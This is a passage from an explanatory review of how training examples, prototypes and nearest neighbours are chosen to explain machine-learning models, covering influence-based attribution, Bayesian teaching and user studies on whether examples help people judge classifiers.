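Coverage is the total similarity of the candidates to their closest selected text, the same kind of total that SPOTgreedy maximises. The cost is lower for texts with more influence. Setting λ to 0 simply follows the ranking, while setting it to 1 considers only coverage. These are the scores in decibels for sets of ten:

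| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Influence and coverage (λ = 0.5) | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Coverage only (λ = 1) | −19.5 | −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Better coverage slightly improved the sets chosen by both influence methods, but they still scored far below random sets. With BM25, combining rank and coverage worked better than either alone.

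### Long gradients and short ones

Oddly, the ten least influential texts explain an output better than the ten most influential. Schoenegger and Roth argue that removing the least influential texts is least likely to change the model's answer, which suits an explanation meant to support that answer. They also point out that influence differs from similarity, because a model can learn from a contrasting text.

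A simpler explanation is the length of the gradients. The car insurance page has nothing to do with eggs, but it scores almost 0 dB because its gradient is close to zero. If the training data also included a chapter on cooking eggs at altitude, with a gradient of (40, 30), that gradient would point in exactly the right direction and the chapter would have the highest influence of all, at 250. But because the weights have to add up to 1, the chapter on its own would overshoot and score −19.1 dB.

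Something similar probably happened in the experiments. If all the gradients were equally long, no selection could score below about −6 dB. A score of −22.9 dB means the error was roughly 14 times as long as the output's gradient, so the top-ranked texts must have had very long gradients. Schoenegger and Roth report that other rules for the weights gave similar rankings in preliminary tests. But if the weights did not have to add up to 1, the best weights could never score below 0 dB, because setting them all to zero would give 0 dB. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked texts were irrelevant.

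The high scores for BM25 also need caution, because a few duplicates in Tülu 3 may have raised the average. At 22.2 dB, the squared error is 0.6% of the gradient's squared length. Ten texts could hardly come that close unless one of them was nearly a copy of the example.

### Checking the score by fine-tuning

Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by comparing the probability of the original output after one more training step on the selected texts with its probability after a step on the same number of random texts. If the selected texts support the output, they should raise its probability more. To test the procedure, they trained on the example itself, which raised the probability more than a random text did in 98.5% of cases.

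Across all selections, the relevance score had almost no correlation with this measure (0.09). Among selections above 0 dB, the correlation was 0.58, which Schoenegger and Roth take as support for the score. However, when the appendix separates these selections by ranking method, the correlations are positive for BM25 (0.48 to 0.53) but negative for DataInf and LESS (−0.06 to −0.42). The check therefore supports the score only for texts that BM25 selected.

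Fine-tuning also can't show whether avoiding redundancy helps. A small training step improves an output roughly in proportion to the average influence of the texts in it. In the egg example, that average is 24 for the three copies of the recipe and 22 if the altitude page replaces one of them. The three copies would therefore score higher in a fine-tuning test, although a reader would learn more from the mixed set.

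The study had no human participants, and Schoenegger and Roth say that a relevant selection of texts can still be unfaithful to the model. Their method also explains one output at a time and doesn't describe the training data as a whole, so a text on a subject that nobody asks about might never appear in any explanation. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that influence scores for a particular task give only a partial view of how the data shaped the model.

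### What the influential texts contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential texts contain what the model needed to learn. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing "himself" or "herself". For outputs that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

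The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten training texts mentioned both names. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

A fragment like this may have influenced the model by making "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer, but it explains little to a reader. Learning a fact also seems to depend on many texts at once. The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of the facts that its training data covered reasonably well, and removing the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Even a perfect choice of ten texts might therefore explain only a small part of what the model had learned.

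When many training texts repeat the same fact, they are harder to find as well as tedious to read. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, the influence method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of them were in its top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

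A reader needs only one or two of the 50 documents, so it would not matter if a method missed most of them. But if fewer than five of them are in the method's top 50, its top ten could easily contain none.

Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual measure of prediction error. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, the gradient for that word includes a factor of 1 − p, so a word with a probability of 99% contributes very little, even if it states the relevant fact. Removing this factor and using only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document raised one simple method's score from 1% to 100% in a test with 50 documents per fact. BM25 also did well throughout, because the invented names made the right documents easy to recognise.

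### ProtoTEx: a text classifier with its own prototypes

An earlier design, *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), compares each input with a small set of prototypes instead of ranking the training texts by influence. It detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. The classifier turns a sentence into an embedding, measures its distance to 20 prototypes, which are learned vectors, and uses a weighted sum of the distances to choose between "propaganda" and "not propaganda".

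Training rewards correct answers and penalises two averages:

average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training sentence

average squared distance from each training sentence to its nearest prototype

The first keeps the prototypes close to real sentences, and the second makes them cover the data. One of the 20 prototypes is a negative prototype for sentences without propaganda, which have little else in common. The classifier and the same language model without prototypes both had an F1 score of 0.75.

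ProtoTEx has no projection step like ProtoPNet's, so its prototypes remain lists of numbers. Readers see the nearest training sentence, which approximates the prototype the classifier uses. The prototypes were also redundant. When Das and colleagues listed the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, the 100 entries included only 17 different sentences. Rescaling the distances during training raised that number to 88.

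For the user test, Das and colleagues chose 20 sentences, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Participants saw five training sentences with each and predicted the classifier's answer, a test of simulatability. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones.

Das and colleagues put chance at 40% because two of the five possible responses counted as correct, whichever answer the classifier gave. The responses were definitely propaganda, probably, probably not, definitely not, and "I have no idea". But someone who guessed yes or no at random, and never chose "no idea", would be right half the time, which equals the score with ProtoTEx's examples.

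The difference between the two groups comes from the "no idea" responses, which made up 8% of responses with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% with random ones. Among the remaining responses, about 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones. ProtoTEx's examples made people more willing to guess, but there is no sign that they guessed better. Judging by the percentages, each group probably gave about 60 responses, in which case the groups differ by only four correct responses.

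In a second task, participants judged for themselves whether a sentence was propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without any examples and 44% with random ones. With ProtoTEx's examples, their accuracy fell between these two figures when the classifier was right half the time, so they would have done better without examples. When participants also saw the classifier's prediction, they were right 84% of the time if it was correct and 26% if it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly followed it.

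Later designs have kept the basic idea. *Learning to Explain* (2025) uses prototypes to explain how large language models classify text. It starts from cluster centres and links each one to its nearest training sentence.

### Reading a corpus through selected texts

To learn what a collection of texts contains, one can select texts without starting from an output. Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *Big Meaning*, did this for 2,530 Malaysian news articles about refugees. In this kind of research, people read texts closely and give passages short labels, called codes, for the attitudes they express. Flanders and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 produce rough codes for every article, then looked for the set of articles with the highest value of

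sum over all codes of √(number of times the code occurs in the set)

The first occurrence of a code adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so a new attitude adds more than one already in the set. The set could be no longer than 20 average articles, which left room for 34 short ones.

Three people then coded these articles, mixed with 18 random ones, without knowing which were which. They found about 2.7 distinct codes per 1,000 characters in the selected articles and 1.4 in the random ones. The first 30,000 characters of the selected articles touched on nearly all the themes the coders identified, while more than 70,000 characters of random articles did not. An earlier attempt did no better than random selection because GPT-3.5 assigned codes to many irrelevant passages.

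These 34 articles are useful for discovering which attitudes exist but unreliable for estimating how common they are, because the method is designed to favour variety. Some serve as prototypes and others as criticisms, but they are not labelled as such. They also don't cover everything in the collection, since the coders were still finding new codes at the end.

Other methods choose texts closer to the majority. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) groups customer reviews by their embeddings and takes the review nearest the centre of each of the largest groups, so it could miss a rare but serious complaint. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) selects ten passages to label each topic and five to decide whether to merge topics, weighting relevance at 0.7 and diversity at 0.3. Even a few texts per topic can mean a lot of reading, since the topic models Hoyle and colleagues tested had 50 topics each, and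 seven documents per topic would make 350 for the whole collection.

### Billions of documents

Collections for training language models are far larger. *Organize the Web* (2025) divided a web collection of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 clusters. One prototype per cluster would represent about eight billion tokens on average. The clusters reflected a page's subject much more than its format, and this changed little with 576 clusters. A list of prototypes could therefore show that the collection includes medicine and sport but give a poor idea of its mix of news reports, forums and product pages.

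*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) selects the document nearest the centre of each cluster as training data for a model. It needs at least as many clusters as selected documents, so the clustering takes a lot of computation, and the selected set is far too long for a person to read. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead compares collections by listing properties that are more frequent in one than in another.

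Explaining single outputs is also difficult at this scale. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of about five million sentences to limit computation, although their largest model was trained on only 5.6 billion tokens. OLMo 2, a model with public training data, was trained on 4.6 trillion. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions intractable for that much text, so their system, *OLMoTrace*, searches for exact matches instead. It finds word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance using BM25.

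The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. For an answer of that length, it can keep 23 sequences and retrieve up to 230 passages before merging any that overlap, so the order of the list matters a lot. When a language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, those listed first averaged 1.82.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The search can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code leaves only short matches, which many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

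## Invented creatures: which examples people choose when they teach

The methods described so far choose examples by a formula, and people see the result only afterwards, if at all. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (February 2026), Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette instead had people choose examples for a learner, then checked which formulas would have made similar choices.

The 24 participants, university students taking part for course credit, imagined they were astrobiologists training newcomers to recognise alien species. The three species, daxes, veps and bems, were invented, so nobody already had an idea of a typical dax, as they would of a typical dog. Each species is a gradual series from one creature to a quite different one, with colour, shape and size changing together, so a single number from 0 to 1 can give a member's position in the series.

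Participants saw a selection of members of a species and chose one, two or three to teach someone about it. Each participant answered three times for each number, giving 72 answers per number.

### Four rules for choosing from the same series

Qiu and colleagues represented each picture by its embedding from an image network, either ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and distance is 1 minus similarity. They compared four rules:

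typicality of one member = its average similarity to all members

joint representativeness of a set = sum over all members of the similarity to the closest chosen example

diversity of a set = sum over all pairs of chosen examples of the distance between them

combination = joint representativeness + diversity

The typicality rule scores each creature separately and takes the highest scores. The other rules look for the set with the best total.

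Joint representativeness is better known as facility location, because it also describes the problem of deciding where to open shops or depots. Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, gives an example with four customers and five possible sites, where each customer uses the open site they value most. Site 4 alone is worth 2.30. Adding site 5 raises the total to 2.85, and then adding site 2 raises it to 3.00. Site 2 would be worth 1.85 on its own, but it adds only 0.15 because just one customer prefers it to the sites already open. Similarly, a training example adds little if it resembles one already chosen. SPOTgreedy maximises the same kind of total, and *Submodlib* (2022), a paper on a software library for such functions, notes the close relation to k-medoids.

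Suppose nine creatures are evenly spaced at positions 0 to 8, and similarity is 1 minus a eighth of the gap between them. The rules then choose as follows, with one set shown where several tie:

| Rule | One example | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 4 | 3 and 4 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Joint representativeness | 4 | 2 and 6 | 1, 4 and 7 |
| Diversity | any | 0 and 8 | 0, 8 and any other |
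| Combination | 4 | 1 and 7 | 0, 4 and 8 |

When people choose only one example, typicality, joint representativeness and the combination always favor the same one, and diversity can't be scored because there are no pairs. Only the tasks in which people choose two or three examples can distinguish these rules.

Maximising diversity is a poor way to choose the third example, because it can produce a near-copy of one of the first two. In the table, a third creature adds the same total distance wherever it is. Cosine distance behaves more like the square of the gap, so a creature right beside one of the ends adds more than one in the middle. With the ends at 0 and 8, position 1 adds 1 + 49 = 50, while position 4 adds 16 + 16 = 32. This probably explains why ResNet-50's three most diverse creatures were at 0, 0.11 and 1 on average.

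The combination weights its two parts equally, but joint representativeness has one term for every member, while diversity has one for each pair of chosen examples. Choosing three examples from nine creatures gives nine terms for representativeness and three for diversity. With three examples from 1,000 photographs, diversity would have little effect on the result, so the formula would need different weights.

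### From the middle to the ends

When people could show only one creature, they most often chose the midpoint (19 of 72 answers, or 26.4%). The two ends came next, with nine answers (12.5%) each. Qiu and colleagues infer that some people prefer an extreme example even when they can show only one. The evidence for this is thin, because the paper's chance figures suggest that there were nine creatures to choose from, and random choice would then give each about eight answers. On average, single choices were not reliably closer to the midpoint than random ones. However, there is other evidence that teachers differ. Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, found three distinct strategies among people teaching a robot a simple threshold.

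When people could choose more examples, they chose ones nearer the ends of the range. The most popular pair was the two ends, and the most popular trio added the midpoint. On average, the examples in a pair were about 61% of the range apart, compared with 38% for random pairs. The outermost examples in a trio were about 91% of the range apart, compared with 57% for random trios.

To compare the rules with people, Qiu and colleagues used two scores: the average distance of the chosen creatures from the midpoint, and the largest distance between any two of them. The table shows how far each rule was from the participants, averaged over the two scores:

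| Rule | ResNet-50, two examples | ResNet-50, three | ViT-B/16, two | ViT-B/16, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Joint representativeness | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Diversity | 0.246 | 0.085 | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Combination | 0.143 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.040 |

Typicality matched people's choices poorly because it keeps choosing neighbours near the middle. The paper reports that, over all the tasks, joint representativeness best matched the spread of people's choices, with errors of 0.072 for ResNet-50 and 0.071 for ViT-B/16. The combination best matched their distance from the midpoint, with errors of 0.095 and 0.066. The combination also accounts better for people's preference for the very ends, which joint representativeness mostly avoids.

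Typicality clearly fails even with 24 students, but the order of the other rules is unclear. Some quite different choices also get the same scores. For example, the pair 0 and 0.5 and the pair 0.25 and 0.75 are both 0.25 from the midpoint on average, and both have a spread of 0.5. With two examples, the diversity rule picked both ends of every species whichever network supplied the embeddings, so its error should be the same for both networks, but the published errors are 0.246 and 0.180.

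For similar reasons, the paper's conclusion that ViT-B/16 judges similarity more the way people do has only weak support. When the typicality rule chose one example using ResNet-50, it picked the midpoint, which was also people's favourite. But its error was 0.181, compared with 0.109 using ViT-B/16, which led it to pick off-centre creatures, at 0.38 on average. When people's choices range from the middle to the ends, an off-centre creature can be closer to their average than the midpoint is, even if few people would choose it. The abstract of *What Makes a Good Example?* in the University of California's eScholarship repository leaves out the conclusion about ViT-B/16.

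### Bayesian teaching

Joint representativeness measures how well a set covers the data, but a teacher also cares about what the learner will conclude. Bayesian teaching makes that conclusion the goal. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows the truth h and shows examples d with a probability proportional to

(probability that the learner believes h after seeing d)^α

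The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random among the true examples. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose a species covers all the positions from 0 to 8, but a learner knows only that it covers an unbroken stretch of them. Examples at 3 and 5 leave 16 possible stretches, because the lower limit could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the upper limit 5, 6, 7 or 8. Examples at 2 and 6 leave nine, and examples at 0 and 8 leave only the right one. If the learner considers the remaining stretches equally likely, the probability of the right conclusion is 1/16, 1/9 or 1, respectively. The teacher is therefore nine times as likely to show the two ends as to show 2 and 6, although 2 and 6 represent the series better.

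A learner who knows that the teacher reasons this way can infer more from the examples. Someone teaching the full range would rarely show 2 and 6, so a learner who sees that pair should suspect a species with a narrower range. The full model alternates between the teacher's reasoning and the learner's until the probabilities stop changing.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, with most lines of medium length. They asked 28 students to choose three cards each to teach someone about the distribution of lengths. Nearly half chose one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one in between. Three cards drawn at random would give this mixture only about 18% of the time.

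Another 84 people saw three cards and rated how likely other lines were to belong to the same category. They accepted a narrower range of lengths when told that a teacher had chosen the cards than when told that the cards were a random sample. Viewers of prototypes may make the same inference. If they assume that the prototypes mark the limits of a dataset, when the prototypes are actually central examples, they will underestimate how varied the dataset is.

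In another experiment, 18 people taught other people the position of a rectangle by marking two points, and the computer showed whether each point was inside or outside. They preferred to put inside points in the corners and outside points just beyond the edge. Condensation also keeps such boundary examples, but for a classifier.

Two opposite corners define a rectangle, but a real dataset may have no examples near its corners. A collection of dog photographs might include no dog that is extreme in size, coat and pose all at once. The invented species' features all change together, so an example at either end is extreme in all of them. People's preference for teaching with these extremes may therefore not carry over to photographs.

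### Matching the data or correcting a belief

MMD-critic matches the distribution of the data, so its best ten prototypes for the street scenes left out night scenes, which made up 3% of the data. If the goal is for viewers to know that night scenes exist, Bayesian teaching would include one. Night scenes would then make up a tenth of the examples, and a viewer who took the examples as a random sample would overestimate how common night scenes are in the data.

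The two approaches partly overlap. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) treat MMD-critic as a form of Bayesian teaching in which what is taught is the data distribution itself. The implied learner assumes that the whole dataset is distributed like the examples. They argue that every explanation method relies on some model of the learner, and that researchers should state that model so others can test it.

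Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied the idea to an image classifier based on ResNet-50. In each of 150 trials, participants saw an image and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one the classifier had chosen. Some also saw two example images from each category. The method scored each set of four examples by

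fit to the chosen category's examples / (fit to those examples + fit to the other category's examples)

The score is the probability that a simulated learner would give the classifier's answer. If an image has a fit of 0.6 to the flagpole examples and 0.1 to the barn examples, the score for "flagpole" is about 0.86. Examples counted as helpful if they scored above 0.8.

People who saw helpful examples, category names and heat maps of the important pixels predicted 55.0% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 49.8% for people who saw only the image and the names. The classifier was wrong in two thirds of the trials, and people tended to expect it to agree with them. The full explanation raised their accuracy from 32.5% to 44.0% when the classifier was wrong, but lowered it from 85.3% to 78.9% when the classifier was right.

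The heat maps seem to account for the gain. Across all 631 participants, seeing examples made no significant difference. Among those who saw examples, helpful ones worked better than a mix of helpful and misleading ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. The method had selected the helpful examples to lead a learner to the classifier's actual answer, yet they did little to correct people's belief that the classifier would be right.

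One likely reason is that the simulated learner used the same network as the classifier. Examples that lead this network to label a barn a flagpole may not have the same effect on a person. The method also treats all people alike. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) instead chose examples for a simulated learner that could initially tell apart only two of four classes. In a study with 100 people, these examples raised accuracy at predicting a classifier's answers by 11.5% on traffic signs compared with Bayesian teaching, but made no significant overall difference on birds. Because participants first studied just two classes to make them resemble the simulated learner, the study did not test whether the method can adapt to people's existing differences.

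### When someone has to learn from the examples

The trainees in the study of invented species were imaginary, so Qiu and colleagues could measure which creatures people chose, but not whether anyone would learn more from the creatures at the two ends than from a more central pair. People's choices are a guide to good teaching only if people know what helps a learner.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, did test learners, but on a different task. They asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of beads by making one necklace of ten beads that contained all three. Another 295 people each saw one necklace at a time and tried to identify the patterns. A Bayesian teaching model also made necklaces, favouring those that could be misread in fewer ways. For one set of patterns, it favoured a necklace with 13 wrong readings over one with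 46.

Learners did better with the model's necklaces than with random ones containing the right patterns, but best with those made by people. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers expected learners to read a necklace from left to right, which the model did not take into account. Adding this expectation to the model brought its choices closer to the teachers'.

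## Drawings, numerals and reviews: whether examples help people judge a model

The learners in the bead experiment had to find patterns that a teacher had in mind. People who see examples next to a model's answers may also need to learn to predict those answers and notice when they are wrong. In the example with seven points, a classifier that labels everything above 3 as B mislabels the A point at 7. Someone who understands the two classes might still recognise the point as an A. Someone who can predict the model knows it will answer B. Someone who can catch its errors rejects that answer, while someone who trusts the model too much accepts it.

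An explanation can improve one of these abilities without improving the others. For example, a person could predict all seven of the classifier's answers without suspecting that one is wrong. Most experiments measure only one or two of the four outcomes, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

### Bicycles that look like glasses

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. The researchers added two kinds of example from the network's training data. "Normative" examples were other people's drawings of the object the player was trying to draw. "Comparative" examples were similar-looking drawings of other objects. If the network failed to recognise a player's bicycle, the player might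 see either other people's bicycles or pairs of glasses that resembled the player's drawing.

After such a failure, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinion of it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised the players.

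Both results concern what players felt. Because the network had just made a mistake, a higher opinion of its abilities is not clearly a good outcome. If a player learns from an explanation that the network confuses bicycles with glasses and then thinks less of the network, the explanation may have worked.

### Ten reviews to learn from

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether examples can teach people a category well enough to use it without help. The task was to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. People are bad at this, but a simple classifier based on which words occur in a review was right 86.3% of the time. It had learned, for instance, that the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places.

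The experiment had 480 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, in six groups of 80. One group had no training, and three practised on ten reviews. After judging each review, they saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that most influenced the classifier, coloured green for genuine and red for fake. A fifth group read guidelines, such as that genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room, and the sixth had both guidelines and examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

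The three groups that had only examples differed in how the researchers chose them. One group's reviews were random. For another, a method called SP-LIME looked for the ten reviews whose coloured words covered as much as possible of what mattered to the classifier:

total = sum of the importance of every word coloured in at least one chosen review

The third method, spaced repetition, counts a word only if it is coloured again at least three reviews later. "Chicago" would count if it were coloured in the first and fourth reviews, but not if it were coloured only in the first and second.

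All five trained groups scored around 60%, better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the groups given guidelines (p = 0.018) or random examples (p = 0.007). Because the groups were the same size, the smallest p-value also means that the random-examples group had the highest average score. The differences among the trained groups could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 answers per group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points from choosing examples better, but not a large one.

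A smaller study with 16 graduate students, who thought aloud, suggests why people learned so little from the examples. Of the 12 who trained on examples, seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the coloured words indicated that a review was deceptive or genuine.

Lai and colleagues distinguish models that imitate human judgement, as in recognising objects, from models that discover patterns people don't know. In the recipe experiment, participants could use what they already knew about chili. Hardly anyone has similar knowledge of fake reviews, and a typical fake looks much like any other review. Examples seem much better at reminding people of a category they already know than at teaching them a new one.

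Memory was also part of the problem. In a second experiment with 480 people, all trained with guidelines and examples, accuracy rose above 70% when the red and green words stayed visible during the test. Colouring the important words all in blue, without showing which answer each supported, made no significant difference. An earlier study had reached similar accuracy with almost no training, though it also showed people the classifier's answers. The training may therefore have let people manage without those answers, but it did not make them more accurate than people in the earlier study.

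### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) used the same method of choosing examples throughout and varied how familiar the material was. They asked 96 English speakers to check a neural network's readings of handwritten numerals. Half were ordinary digits and half were in Kannada, an Indian script the participants didn't know. Before each half, participants saw what each numeral looks like on average.

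Each of the 42 images came with the network's answer and three nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to it in the features that the network relied on. The network was wrong about 18 of the images. Participants rated their agreement with each answer from 1 to 5, where a 4 or 5 counted as accepting it and a 1 or 2 as rejecting it. They also rated how helpful the examples were:

| | Ordinary digits | Kannada numerals |
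|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness, right answers (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness, wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out undecided ratings of 3, since the published counts for right answers are slightly below the 1,152 ratings that 96 people would give to 12 images. If so, the decided ratings of Kannada errors accepted them more often than they rejected them. Participants spent no longer on these errors than on errors with ordinary digits, about 15 seconds in each case. Their trust in the system, measured by a questionnaire after each half, did not differ significantly between the scripts.

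The same people judged both scripts, so differences between people cannot explain the gap. The numerals themselves could explain part of it, because some scripts may be easier to misread than others. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on a measure of visual similarity, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Everyone in Ford and Keane's experiment saw examples, so the experiment can't establish their conclusion that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Without the examples, people might have caught fewer errors, or more. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane describe, included a group without examples but used only ordinary digits. In that experiment, the examples made the network's errors look more acceptable, although people still recognised them as errors.

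This effect makes sense for nearest neighbours. If a network classifies a badly written 7 as a 1, the most similar 1s are likely to be badly written too, and they may look a lot like 7s. Someone new to the script sees four similar shapes and has little reason to doubt the network's answer, though someone who has read digits since childhood can still tell the 7 from the 1s.

Experts can still be misled, however. In the lung-nodule study by Gallée and colleagues, four of the six radiologists had more than nine years of experience, and five classified nodules every day. As a group, they were still least accurate when prototypes accompanied a wrong prediction, although the flat images limited how much of their expertise they could use.

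### Typical examples instead of close ones

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tests showing non-experts examples that are more typical of the predicted class. If the network reads an image as a 4, the person sees three typical 4s, even if other 4s are more similar to the image. If the network is wrong, the person should then be able to see that.

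The method first finds the parts of the image that matter for each numeral. A technique called LIME alters patches of an image and fits a simple model to the effect on the network's answer. Ford and Keane run it on 1,000 images of each numeral and keep the patches that matter repeatedly. They then blank out each patch across many images and discard it if the network's confidence hardly changes. After removing near-duplicates, they score every training image of the predicted numeral:

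misfit = sum over the important patches of the squared pixel differences from the numeral's median image

The three images with the lowest misfit become the explanation. The median image is artificial and only serves as a reference point.

The seven points show the idea in one dimension. When the classifier labels the A point at 7 as B, the nearest B example, at 6, is only one unit away and makes the answer look reasonable. The most typical B example, the median at 5, is two units away, which makes the mismatch easier to notice.

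The formula compares each training image with the median but does not use the image the network is classifying. Unless the method first narrows the search to similar images, every image classified as a 4 will come with the same three examples. Those examples would be prototypes of the numeral, so the study comes close to directly testing prototypes against nearest neighbours.

In that test, 98 people judged 36 Kannada numerals, half of which the network had misread. One group saw three nearest neighbours with each image and the other saw three typical examples:

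| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Agreement with right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the network | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements of the network | 21% | 17% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of the network's errors but not of its right answers. The gain was a modest five percentage points, or about two of the 36 images per person. If the groups judged the right answers equally well, both of those images would be errors that the typical examples helped people spot. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system or their satisfaction with it.

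Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes can keep people from accepting a model's answer too readily. They say that a prototype that conflicts with a person's own idea of the category interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes the person think more carefully, but they did not test this. The Kannada result supports only part of the argument. A visible mismatch helped people reject wrong answers, but they decided almost three seconds faster, which does not look like more careful thought. They also had no firm idea of what the numerals should look like, so a prototype had little to conflict with. The radiologists did have prior knowledge of their categories, but prototypes did not make them more critical.

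Ford and Keane did not compare their method with a simpler way of finding typical examples, such as taking the medoids of each numeral, so the patches may be unnecessary. The images were also clean, centred numerals, for which a median makes sense. Closeness to a median image would be a poor measure of how typical a photograph of a dog is.

### When the model was wrong about the neighbours too

Gallée and colleagues cite *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that prototypes give people a clear sign when a prediction is unreliable. Chen, Liao and colleagues did find such a sign, but they used nearest neighbours as examples, not prototypes.

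The study had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half read facts such as a person's age, occupation and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a random forest's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, each with its true answer and the forest's prediction.

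People shown neighbours did better than either people or the forest alone. They were right about 71% of the time on both the income and biography tasks, compared with about 60% for people alone. The forest alone was right on 62.5% of the cases, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. People shown feature contributions were right 60.6% of the time on income and 64.4% on biographies.

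The published counts for the two tasks, added together, show where the difference arose:

| Explanation and prediction | Cases | Right alone | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, model right | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Neighbours, model right | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Features, model wrong | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Neighbours, model wrong | 78 | 38 | 34 |

When the model was right, people made the same number of correct decisions whether they saw feature contributions or neighbours. When it was wrong, people who saw feature contributions lost about half of the correct answers they would have given on their own, while people who saw neighbours lost very few.

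Seeing the model's other mistakes gave people most of their protection against its errors. In 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, it had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. In the other 55 cases, they were right only 14 times. The model was never wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was correct, so two wrong neighbours were a reliable sign of an error, but most errors lacked that sign.

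An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no such advantage for examples. Chen and colleagues point out that it used only examples the model had classified correctly, so participants could not see this sign. They also note that prototypes do not provide it directly, because a prototype represents a class and gives little information about how the model does on cases similar to the one being judged. People can still notice that a case looks unlike the prototypes, as they seem to have done with the Kannada numerals, but they have to judge the resemblance themselves.

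Reading a record of mistakes takes less knowledge of the subject. The five participants who did worst alone improved from an average of 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers picked these five for their low first scores, and low scores tend to be partly due to bad luck.

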